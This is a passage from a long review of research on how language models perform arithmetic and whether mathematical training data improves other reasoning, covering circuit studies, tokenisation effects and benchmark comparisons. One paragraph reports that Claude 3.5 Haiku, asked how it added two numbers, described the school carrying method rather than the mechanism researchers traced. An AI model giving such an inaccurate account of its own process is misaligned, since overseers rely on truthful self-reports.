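Occasional slips in applying a known rule explain the results less well for GPT-3.5 after Dave and colleagues fine-tuned it. If fine-tuning had made the model apply a known rule more reliably, accuracy should have risen at every length. For example, halving a slip rate of 2% per step would raise accuracy from 92% to 96% on lists of 5 numbers, and from 14% to 37% on lists of 100. Instead, accuracy rose on short inputs and fell slightly on long ones. This is better evidence that the model relies on stored cases than the decline in accuracy with length is, although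 fine-tuning may also have changed how much working the model wrote.

### What the mistakes look like

The mistakes are more informative than the score. In the decimal expression that GPT-4 got wrong, it computed the last product as −530.356 instead of −530.556, a one-digit error that looks like a slip. Llama 2 13B, given a modulo-10 expression, copied long stretches of it under successive step headings and then answered 152, although the answer had to be a single digit. It seems to have no working procedure for the task. Both models do worse on longer expressions, but probably for different reasons.

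A more systematic check would be to give a model each addition separately, with the correct running total, and count the errors. If it got 99% of the single additions right but far fewer than 37% of the 100-number lists, then it would be making errors other than slips in addition, such as losing its place in the list.

*Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models learning long multiplication quickly got the first and last digits of a product right but struggled with the middle ones, so accuracy across digit positions was U-shaped. The last digit of 347 × 285 depends only on 7 × 5, and the leading digits of the two numbers give a fair guess at the first digit, but a middle digit depends on several products and their carries. Deng and colleagues conclude that models learn easy shortcuts first and more complex patterns later, and never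 learn the algorithm. The U-shape alone doesn't establish that, because a model that follows the algorithm would also have the most chances to make a mistake in the middle columns.

In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), the most detailed study of addition errors, Wen, Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Most wrong digits were off by one, and they clustered where the columns to the right were close to producing another carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Measured in hundreds, that is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the whole-number part, 1, is the carry. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity with a random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and then drops the fraction. Such an error wouldn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 0.98 it would make the model carry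 when it shouldn't about a third of the time. The resulting curve fitted the observed error rates well (R² = 0.80).

They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a quantity off a model's internal activity. One recovered the last digit of the column's own sum with 98.6% accuracy, and another recovered the carry with 96.8%. When they used probe readings to overrule inconsistent digits, the share of correct digits rose from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a variant of this correction, supplying the true carry raised the share to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. So the carry is the weak point, which makes sense because the model writes its answer from the left and needs each carry before it has written any of the columns that the carry comes from.

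Errors like these fit a general procedure with an imprecise part. Recalling stored sums wouldn't produce them, and neither would the method children learn at school.

Unfamiliar symbols are another test, because a model can't use a stored sum it doesn't recognise. De Leeuw and colleagues used the same five additions in every prompt and changed only the dictionary of symbols, so the sums can't explain why some dictionaries produced lower scores. *Addition in Four Movements* cites earlier findings that models good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. Random errors would sometimes make the two answers differ, but a consistent preference for one order would count against a general rule.

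### Inside the calculation

Researchers can also interfere with a model while it calculates. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues ran prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". The components that matter are those whose replacement shifts the answer, and together they form a circuit. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit alone kept 96% of the full model's performance. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

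Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of those neurons to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, favours answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. Many of these patterns together support the right answer, and none determines it alone. On problems where one type of neuron should help, switching off all the neurons of that type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had enough relevant neurons, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

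In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly divides addition between separate paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the total is near 92, while another looks up that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, not the process the researchers had traced.

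The lookup for 6 and 9 was also active in text not written as a sum. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes ends at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the lookup helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers swapped in the lookup for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. A stored record of "36 + 59 = 95" would not help with a citation, so the model is reusing a small, general piece of arithmetic.

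In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a larger shared mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition with the same mechanism it uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the relevant internal activity from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The same test showed that in 63% of the month questions it answered wrongly, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

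Much of the model's addition happens in 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Without them, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. With only those 28 left on in that layer, it was still 86%. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains how they add. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by several other numbers. For example, dividing 17 by 2, 5 and 10 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 7. For 6 + 8, separate groups of neurons compute the sum's remainders for these divisors, which are 0, 4 and 4. These remainders fit 14, but also 24 and 34, and larger divisors, such as 100, distinguish between them.

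This makes the "bag of heuristics" look more orderly than its name suggests. A neuron that responds to even totals is a crude rule of thumb on its own, but together with neurons for other remainders, it forms part of a systematic way to add. However, Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, on numbers up to 100. To steer its answers, they had to amplify the remainder signals to ten times their natural strength, so their account probably leaves out other parts of the calculation.

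*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama 3 models on problems written in plain symbols, in Python code and in words, and found that accuracy depended heavily on the format. The smallest model got 21.0% of 2,520 multiplications right in plain symbols and 73.3% as code. A tester who used only the plain version would have badly underestimated how well the model could multiply.

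Many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. Naganna and colleagues copied the activity of these shared neurons from a successful run into a failed run of the same problem. This repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying the activity of random neurons repaired almost none. They infer that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from a separate circuit. But the copied activity comes from late layers, where the model has already partly formed the answer, so the repair may partly consist of copying the answer.

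None of this shows that a general model has one procedure for numbers of every length. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) looked for one in Gemma 2 2B, using numbers of up to nine digits, and found none. Small models trained only on arithmetic can do better. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied that model into a larger one, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the addition circuits for both operations. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) had already trained a small model on binary addition and multiplication, and it could solve problems outside its training data. The architecture can therefore learn a procedure, but training on general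 text may not produce a complete one. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that how these findings fit together is still an open question.

### How the text is cut up

A model can also fail because of how its input is encoded. Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed list. Common strings of letters become single tokens, so "Strawberry" may arrive as "Straw" and "berry". The model never receives the letters separately, so to count the r's it must have learned how many each token contains.

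Numbers cause similar trouble. Llama 3 has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it can answer 347 + 285 with the single token 632, without writing a carry. It receives longer numbers in groups of three digits from the left. Without commas, 34825917 becomes 348, 259 and 17, while 719486 becomes 719 and 486. The final groups, 17 and 486, cover different columns, so the model has to regroup the digits before it can add. Qwen3 avoids this problem because it receives every digit as its own token. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* warns that its conclusions might not hold for models that receive each digit separately.

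Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, measured how tokenization affects counting. They asked GPT-4o-mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's, with 1,000 strings in each length range. They ran the letters together in one version and formatted them in another so that each letter was its own token.

| String length | Run together, answer only | Run together, written steps | Separate tokens, answer only | Separate tokens, written steps |
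|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 | 15.1% | 9.1% | 15.8% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the longest strings, separate tokens alone barely improved accuracy and written steps alone reduced it, but the two together raised it to 56.1%. The model and its training were the same throughout, so a score of 2.0% didn't prove that the model couldn't count.

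Written steps help because a model has a fixed number of layers. If it answers at once, it performs the same number of successive operations on a string of 10 letters as on one of 1,000. If it writes "1, 2, 3" as it goes, each step can start from the last number written. A fixed number of layers does not make addition or counting impossible in principle, even for inputs of unlimited length. Zhang and colleagues say it does, but the class of circuits they cite, TC⁰, can do both. Such a circuit may still be hard to learn from text.

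A model's accuracy also depends on how it organises its steps. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini exactly what to write at each step, its accuracy at reversing random strings of 10 to 15 characters rose from 8.6% to 35.8%. The model could follow a better procedure than the one it used without those instructions.

Even when the letters are separate tokens and the model writes out its steps, a constant error rate per letter doesn't explain the decline in accuracy. The accuracies in the table imply an error rate of about 0.2% per letter on the shortest strings and 1.7% on the longest, so each step got harder as the string grew. The model also counted b's more accurately than a's (70.8% against 56.1% on the longest strings) and z's more accurately than e's, whereas a pure counting rule wouldn't depend on the letter. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the difference is related to how common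 the letters are in English.

### Which explanations remain

Recent models solve far more problems than they could store, so they can't be storing every problem whole. They may still do so for small sums that are common in training data, and there is good evidence that they store small facts such as 6 + 9 and combine them. The errors and circuits of general models don't fit the idea that they have the school method and apply it perfectly at any length.

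Language models do arithmetic with a mixture of stored facts, estimates and shared procedures, which they can chain together in writing. A model can fail on a longer input because a procedure doesn't extend that far, because small errors add up, because it loses its place or because the tokens obscure the digits. The published scores for the eight 2024 models can't distinguish between these causes. For the strongest current models, errors in carrying out a sound written procedure are the most likely cause of failure on long sums. The circuit studies can't confirm this, because they cover smaller or older models and mostly examine answers given without written working.

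Mathematical training could therefore improve a model's score on long inputs without teaching it a new rule, either by reducing slips or by making it better at writing out the steps.

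## Does mathematical text in pre-training improve other abilities?

Mathematical text in pre-training makes a model much better at mathematics. It helps other abilities less, and how much it helps depends partly on which text it replaces. Developers of mathematics models have often claimed more than this, starting with Google's Minerva team in 2022.

### What the developers claimed

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made Minerva by training PaLM, a family of general models, further on a mixture of 47.5% mathematical web pages, 47.5% research papers and 5% general text. This raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 4.4% to 27.6%. They concluded that such training produces a model that is good at logical reasoning and symbolic manipulation, but their tests were almost all mathematics and science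 problems. The closest to a plain symbolic task was addition, where the largest Minerva got over 80% of 10-digit sums right and over 20% of 18-digit sums. Because these scores are for Minerva alone, they don't show how much of that skill PaLM already had.

In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) further trained Code Llama, Meta's model for programming code, on research papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. The 7-billion-parameter version's score on GSM8K rose from 10.5% to 36.4%. They expected Llemma to adapt to many other tasks, but tested it on mathematics, science and formal proof. Base-model scores can mislead. On 32 multiple-choice SAT questions, Code Llama 7B answered 3 correctly and Llemma answered 17, while random guessing would get about 8. Azerbayev and colleagues explain that Code Llama often failed to end its working with a valid answer, so some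 of the improvement may have come from learning to do so.

The strongest claim is in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which says that mathematical training "amplifies general reasoning capabilities". The evidence is that DeepSeekMath-Base scored higher than the code model it was trained from on BIG-Bench Hard and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On MMLU, the score rose from 42.9% to 54.9%. But the starting model had not been through the last stage of its own training, in which parameter adjustments get smaller and smaller. The finished code model scored 49.1%, so it made about half of the 12-point gain without the mathematical corpus. DeepSeekMath-Base beat the finished model by 5.8 points on MMLU and 4.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard, and some of that difference may have come from the code and general text that made up 20% and 10% of its training mixture.

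### Separating mathematics from extra training

Shao and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, which is better evidence for their claim than the large model is. They gave copies of a general model with 1.3 billion parameters different kinds of further training. The table shows the scores in per cent, including scores on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems.

| Further training | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | MBPP |
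|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 28.1 | 13.0 |
| 400 billion tokens of general text | 25.9 | 27.7 | 13.6 |
| 400 billion tokens of code | 25.0 | 31.5 | 40.0 |
| 150 billion tokens of mathematics | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.2 |
| General text, then mathematics | 33.1 | 32.7 | 13.2 |
| Code, then mathematics | 36.2 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 33.5 | 35.6 | 39.4 |

Training on general text barely changed scores on BIG-Bench Hard, even with more than twice as many tokens as the mathematics, so extra training alone can't explain the 4.4-point gain from mathematics. Code raised scores by 3.4 points, and mathematics and code together raised them more than either alone. The two may have helped with different tasks in the benchmark, which weren't necessarily the symbolic ones.

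The MMLU gain is harder to interpret. Each question has four options, so the original model's 24.5% is about what guessing would achieve. Its 19.5% on the science and mathematics subjects is worse than guessing, which suggests that it often gave no valid answer. The prompts asked for written working, and mathematical web pages contain many worked solutions that end in a clear answer, so part of the gain could be elicitation, as with Llemma's SAT score.

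Training on mathematics did not improve programming. When it followed training on code, the model lost most of what it had learned from the code, and its score on the programming benchmark MBPP fell from 40.0% to 17.0%. Mixing the two kinds of text avoided this catastrophic forgetting, so the loss came from training on them in sequence, not from the mathematics itself.

The kind of mathematical text also mattered. Shao and colleagues trained the same small model on two collections made up mostly or entirely of research papers. Its GSM8K score was 2.9% before this training, 2.7% after training on one collection, and 3.3% after training on the other. Training on their collection of web pages raised it to 23.8%. They caution that papers might still help a larger model, or help in combination with other data. But research papers are full of symbols and proofs, so exposure to mathematical notation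 was evidently not enough to raise this model's score much.

### Taking mathematics out of the corpus

All of these experiments added mathematics to an existing model. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, instead removed it from pre-training. They assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and sorted it into seven domains: web pages, code, text that mixes code with natural language ("Code-NL"), mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They trained one model on the full mixture and another without the mathematics, enlarging the other six domains in proportion so that both models trained on the same number of tokens.

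The models were mixtures of experts, in which many layers contain a set of small sub-networks (experts) and a router sends each token to just a few of them. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other models, two with fewer experts and two without experts, with 1 billion and 5 billion parameters. The table shows how including mathematics changed scores in the main experiment, and in how many of the other four models it raised or lowered each score.

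| Benchmark | Task | Main experiment | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeForces | Programming contests | +37.11% | 1 higher, 1 lower, 2 tied |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming contests | +11.26% | 1 higher, 3 lower |
| CruxEval | Working out what short programs do | −17.30% | 4 higher |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | −6.12% | 2 higher, 2 lower |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | −2.94% | 4 lower |

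The percentages are relative changes:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{score with mathematics} - \text{score without}}{\text{score without}}$$

A large percentage change can be a small difference in points. In the 32-expert model, mathematics raised the CodeForces score from 3.93 to 5.62, a relative gain of 43% but only 1.7 points. In the 5-billion-parameter model, it lowered the HellaSwag score from 63.04 to 61.60, a relative loss of only 2.3% but a similar 1.4 points. Several quite different models scored exactly 1.17 on CodeForces, which looks like the lowest possible score, so these models were probably too weak for the test to measure much.

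The changes also depend on what replaced the mathematics. Suppose that mathematics and code each make up 20% of the full mixture. Without the mathematics, code's share rises to 0.20/0.80, or 25%, so the model trains on a quarter more code. It also trains on a quarter more ordinary web text, from which it would learn how everyday scenes continue. The model trained with mathematics may do worse on MBPP and HellaSwag simply because it saw less code and web text. Zhao and colleagues describe mathematics as competing with other abilities. That is accurate for a developer with a fixed budget, but it doesn't mean that mathematical text itself harms those abilities.

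CruxEval is the closest of the five benchmarks to a symbolic task, and its results are the most contradictory. Including mathematics lowered the score by 17.30% in the main experiment but raised it by between 1.0 and 4.8 points in the other four models, even though those models had less code to learn from. Zhao and colleagues write that the other models show the same qualitative pattern, which is true for HellaSwag but not for CruxEval or LiveCodeBench. Their table also seems to contain copying errors, because several averages are identical for the 32-expert and 16-expert models although the individual scores differ. This study is therefore not a sound basis for concluding that mathematics helps or hurts a model's ability to follow a program.

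The effect within mathematics was large and consistent. Without mathematical text, the 32-expert model's GSM8K score was 25.25 instead of 54.59. On MMLU, including mathematics never raised the score of any of the four models and lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Shao and colleagues had found a gain of 7.8 points on the same benchmark. Their small model had already been trained on a great deal of general text and gained little from more of it, so training on mathematics instead did no harm. Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch, where mathematics displaces text that the model still needs to learn from. The two teams may also have used different prompts.

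### Is code any better?

Zhao and colleagues used the same method to test whether code improves reasoning, as many developers believe. They removed code and enlarged the other domains. The model trained with code was far better at programming, but its average mathematics score was 14.38% lower than that of the model trained without it. Code raised the GSM8K score by only 0.4% and lowered the scores on MATH by 22.64% and on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, by 47.16%. The loss on MATH recurred in all four other models, which were tested on 500 of its problems, but all four did better on OlympiadBench with code.

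Shao and colleagues had viewed code more favourably. Their small model scored 21.9% on GSM8K after training on code and then mathematics, compared with 19.1% after general text and then mathematics. But mixing code and mathematics in a single stage gave 17.6%, lower than the 20.5% from mathematics alone. They suggest that the model was too small to learn both at once. Together, the two studies suggest that code can help a model learn mathematics if it comes first, but interferes if the two are mixed.

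Zhao and colleagues also attribute earlier findings that code helps reasoning to a broader definition of code. One earlier study counted web-page markup as code, and web pages are full of ordinary knowledge and explanation. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs, stripped of their comments. Every run kept Code-NL, text in which code or formulas alternate with explanations, and they credit the earlier gains to mixed text of this kind. That fits their results, but they haven't tested it directly, because none of the runs they describe removes Code-NL by itself.

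*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also casts doubt on the idea that models learn reasoning by understanding programs. Corrupted code with misleading content remained competitive as training data if it kept its surface regularities. Python helped more with reasoning in natural language, while Java and Rust helped more with mathematics. If much of the benefit comes from the layout and repetition of code, text with the same form but no programs in it might work as well. Training on procedural data, which has no natural-language meaning, takes this idea to its extreme.

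### Mathematics laid out like code

Zhao and colleagues took a less extreme approach and looked for mathematical text with a code-like form. They trained FastText, a simple, fast text classifier, to tell 200,000 samples of code from 200,000 samples of ordinary web text. They then ran it on their mathematical corpus and kept whatever it classified as structured. They call these samples "cognitive scaffolds" because they believe the visible structure supports a model's reasoning.

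One of their examples is the problem of finding all integers n such that n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution has a heading for every step. If d is n² + n + 1, then n³ leaves remainder 1 on division by d, so n⁵ leaves the same remainder as n², and n⁵ + n² + 1 reduces to 2n² + 1. Subtracting 2d leaves −2n − 1, so d must divide 2n + 1. That is only possible for small n, and the answers are −2, −1, 0 and 1. A textbook might give the same argument in two sentences of prose, which the classifier would probably not select.

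In the next experiment, the scaffolds replaced part of the ordinary mathematical text, while the total amount of mathematics stayed the same. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56% in relative terms. OlympiadBench rose by 47.78%, a set of college problems by 30.05% and MATH by 23.17%. GSM8K fell by 6.29%, and a Chinese set of school problems fell by 2.00%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these two scores fell because simple problems can be solved directly in ordinary language, and formal structure interferes. A simpler explanation is that the scaffolds displaced the plain worked examples that most resemble school problems. Programming scores fell by about 1%.

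The difference may have come from harder problems and fuller solutions rather than from structure. The scaffolds were about five times as long as the original mathematical texts and averaged 4.4 derivation steps instead of 3.4. The classifier was correct on 97% of its validation samples, but those were samples of code and ordinary text, so that figure doesn't show how well it recognises good mathematical reasoning. To isolate the effect of layout, someone could train one model on solutions with headings and indentation and another on the same solutions without them. Zhao and colleagues also tried only one replacement ratio, and say that more scaffolds might not always be better.

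*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* suggests that scaffolds could also help with program verification, experimental design and causal modelling, but it reports gains only in mathematics. Its lay summary recommends choosing training data by the reasoning patterns it contains instead of by labels such as "code" or "math". This is sensible advice for anyone building a mathematics model, but whether those patterns carry over to other subjects remains open.

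### What the router shows

The experts offered Zhao and colleagues a way to look inside the models. They recorded how often each expert was active while a model worked on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions, then compared models trained on different mixtures. If P and Q are the shares of work that the experts do in two models, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \quad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

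where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero if the two models divide the work identically, and grows as they differ.

Removing code changed the routing of programming questions a great deal and the routing of mathematics questions to some extent. Removing mathematics substantially changed the routing of mathematics questions. Removing the scaffolds had a smaller effect, spread across many experts. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scaffolds improve a kind of reasoning that many domains share, without disrupting how the experts specialise.

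This is weak support for transfer. Removing the scaffolds replaces some mathematical text with other mathematical text, which changes the training data much less than deleting a whole domain, so routing should change less whatever the scaffolds teach. Comparing experts across separately trained models is also risky because their numbering is arbitrary. Expert 12 in one model may do the same job as expert 40 in another, unless the two models began with the same random parameters and developed in similar ways. Even a reliable difference would show only that the model used different experts to handle the questions, not that it reasoned differently.

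### Better mathematical pages

In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia found that mathematical text raised scores in other subjects too, though they made a different kind of comparison. They built a corpus of 133 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. Earlier tools for extracting text from web pages often lost equations or flattened the indentation of code. The team used Lynx, a text-only browser that keeps the layout, and had a language model remove menus and other clutter and put the formulas into one notation.

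They tested the corpus on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens. In each run, the model trained on up to 300 billion more, of which 30% came from a single mathematical corpus and 70% from the same general mixture. These are the scores, in per cent, after the longer runs:

| Mathematical corpus | MATH | MMLU | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
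| OpenWebMath | 34.2 | 65.2 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 52.2 |
| MegaMath-Web | 31.6 | 65.4 | 32.3 | 38.9 | 53.1 |
| FineMath-3+ | 34.6 | 67.9 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 57.6 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 44.2 | 68.2 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 56.2 |

HumanEval+, MBPP+ and MBPP are all programming tests. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues highlight a gain of 14.3 points on MBPP+, but that gain is over FineMath, whose score on this one test is oddly low. Their corpus beat the next-best one by 4.6 points on MBPP+, but the FineMath model did slightly better than theirs on MBPP. On MMLU, their corpus was 0.3 points ahead of FineMath and about 3 points ahead of the other two.

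The programming gains probably come from code rather than mathematics. About 4.3 million of the corpus's 101 million documents contain code snippets, which the new method preserves intact, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues credit the gains to this "incidental yet high-quality code data". Zhao and colleagues would have classed many such pages as Code-NL, so a page that explains a statistical formula and then computes it in Python can count as mathematics in one study but not in the other. Code is a plausible explanation for the gains, but confirming it would require training on the same pages with the code deleted. The gains in general knowledge could similarly come from the corpus's pages on physics, chemistry and economics, which are also MMLU subjects.

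The two studies don't contradict each other. Nvidia kept the proportion of mathematics the same in every run and tested which mathematical pages are best. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a developer should use those tokens for mathematics or for something else. The best mathematical corpus could still be worse for programming or everyday reasoning than the ordinary text it replaced.

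## Does fine-tuning on mathematics problems improve other reasoning?

Fine-tuning a model on short worked solutions to mathematics problems does little to improve its other reasoning and sometimes harms it. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on long solutions both work better, although some of the measured improvement probably comes from models learning to format their answers in a way the grading program accepts.

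Zhou and colleagues compared the widest range of training methods. They tested models that had learned mathematics in five ways: continual pre-training, SFT on a mixture of mathematics, science and engineering questions, SFT on short solutions, SFT on long solutions, and RL.

### Short solutions

For the short solutions, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a general base model, twice. One run used MetaMath, a dataset of solutions in words, and the other used NuminaMath-TIR, whose solutions include snippets of code. They mixed the problems with an equal number of ordinary conversations, because a model whose training ended with hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems could no longer follow other instructions. The baseline was Mistral 7B fine-tuned on the conversations alone.

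Both runs raised the model's GSM8K score, from 40.7% without the mathematics to 72.4% with solutions in words and 67.9% with solutions in code. The table shows how much each kind of training changed scores on eight general benchmarks, in percentage points. DeepSeekMath and Rho-Math were trained by continual pre-training, and MAmmoTH2 was trained on about 10 million of the mixed questions. DeepSeekMath is compared with the code model it started from, and the other four are compared with the same Mistral baseline.

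| Benchmark | DeepSeekMath | Rho-Math | MAmmoTH2 | Short, in words | Short, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | +0.4 | +1.3 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| ProofWriter | −2.6 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| LogiQA | +1.0 | +0.2 | −3.2 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| GPQA | +2.1 | −4.7 | −1.4 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| MMLU-STEM | +6.8 | +0.3 | +2.7 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande | −1.0 | −4.8 | −5.5 | −2.9 | −4.9 |
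| ARC-Challenge | +6.0 | −4.1 | +2.4 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +3.8 | +1.7 | +1.1 | −1.5 | −1.2 |

ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. In ProofWriter, the model must decide whether a set of facts and rules in English proves a statement, and LogiQA contains expert-written logic questions. MMLU-STEM covers the science and technology subjects of MMLU, excluding mathematics. WinoGrande tests common sense, and ARC-Challenge (unrelated to the ARC-AGI games) consists of hard school science questions.

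Each short-solution run improved on two benchmarks and declined on six. (The paper's text gives seven and eight declines, which doesn't match its table.) Zhou and colleagues conclude that continual pre-training generalises better, but the evidence for this is weak. DeepSeekMath improved on six of the eight benchmarks, but it started from a code model with more to gain from ordinary text, and its training mixture included some. Rho-Math improved on only four, and its average change was −1.3 points, slightly worse than either short-solution run.

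The two benchmarks that improved in both short-solution runs, ZebraLogic and ProofWriter, are the closest of the eight to symbolic tasks, but their scores were too low for the gains to be encouraging. The Mistral baseline solved 4.8% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, and the better run solved 7.3%. On ProofWriter the possible answers are true, false and unknown, so guessing would get about a third right, and every Mistral model scored between 32% and 36%. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 was probably too weak for either test to detect a new skill in deduction.

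WinoGrande fell in all five cases, by up to 5.5 points. Mathematics problems rarely call for the kind of everyday knowledge it tests.

To explain why broader data did better, Zhou and colleagues converted the questions in each training set and benchmark into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then plotted them in two dimensions. The MetaMath problems sat close together, while OpenWebMath and MAmmoTH2's data overlapped more with the general benchmarks. If that overlap explains the gains, they are partly in-domain, because the "mathematical" data covered the benchmarks' subjects. The explanation also fits the results poorly, since OpenWebMath is the corpus behind Rho-Math, which gained on only half the benchmarks.

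Other kinds of training data also transfer poorly when the answers are short. Zhou and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment with three other datasets, covering code, mixed reasoning, and general tasks with explanations. None produced broad gains, though the code dataset noticeably improved results on ZebraLogic.

### Long solutions and rewards

The results for long solutions look very different. LIMO and s1.1 both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that had already been trained to follow general instructions. LIMO was fine-tuned on its 817 mathematics problems, and s1.1 on 1,000 problems, mostly mathematical, with a few on subjects such as law and logic. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to shorten the s1.1 solutions to about 419 tokens on average, and fine-tuned another copy of the Qwen model on the shortened solutions.

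| Benchmark | Before | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| CruxEval | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
| LogiQA | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| GPQA | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

LIMO improved on all six benchmarks, with its largest gain, 18.1 points, on ZebraLogic. It also gained 8.2 points on CruxEval, the test about short programs. Both tests require a model to follow exact rules, so these gains are better evidence of symbolic transfer than anything in the Mistral runs. But s1.1, which had similar training, lost 3.4 points on CruxEval, so LIMO's gain there may depend on the particular solutions it was trained on.

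The shortened version is the most useful control in the study. It used the same questions and starting model, but scored below the original model on every benchmark except GPQA. This rules out the problems themselves as the source of the gains. The gains came from something in the long solutions, perhaps the checking and backtracking, or perhaps simply because they trained the model to write more. LIMO's answers to the ZebraLogic puzzles averaged 2,710 tokens, up from 683 before training.

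A few hundred examples are also very little from which to learn deduction, so elicitation seems the likelier explanation.

For RL, Zhou and colleagues compared four SimpleRL models with their Qwen2.5 base models on GPQA, LogiQA, ARC-Challenge and the programming test HumanEval. Another team had trained the SimpleRL models with rewards for correct mathematical answers. Scores rose in 13 of the 16 comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one. The 7-billion-parameter general model rose from 39.4% to 51.0% on GPQA but changed little on the other three tests. One version of a mathematics model, which had SFT before the RL, gained 20.8 points on GPQA and lost 13.4 on HumanEval.

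The gains from RL need a different baseline from LIMO's because the RL models started from base models, whereas LIMO started from a model already trained to respond to questions. After RL on mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B scored 92.2% on ARC-Challenge, up from 79.7%, and 63.9% on LogiQA, up from 54.8%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary assistant version of the same model, scores 93.3% and 65.4%. RL on mathematics therefore raised the base model's scores to roughly the level reached by general instruction training, so a good part of the gain may come from learning to answer questions. The RL comparison also left out ZebraLogic and CruxEval, so it includes no test close to a plain symbolic task.

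### An audit of reasoning models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 publicly available models that do well at mathematics. They sorted 12 benchmarks into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (science questions, programming, planning and medical examinations) and non-reasoning tasks (conversation, following instructions, spotting false statements and common sense about time).

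To compare models that had improved at mathematics by different amounts, they defined a Transferability Index. For each benchmark b in a group g, they took the relative gain over the original model and averaged it over the group:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{b \in g} \left( \frac{\text{after}_b}{\text{before}_b} - 1 \right)$$

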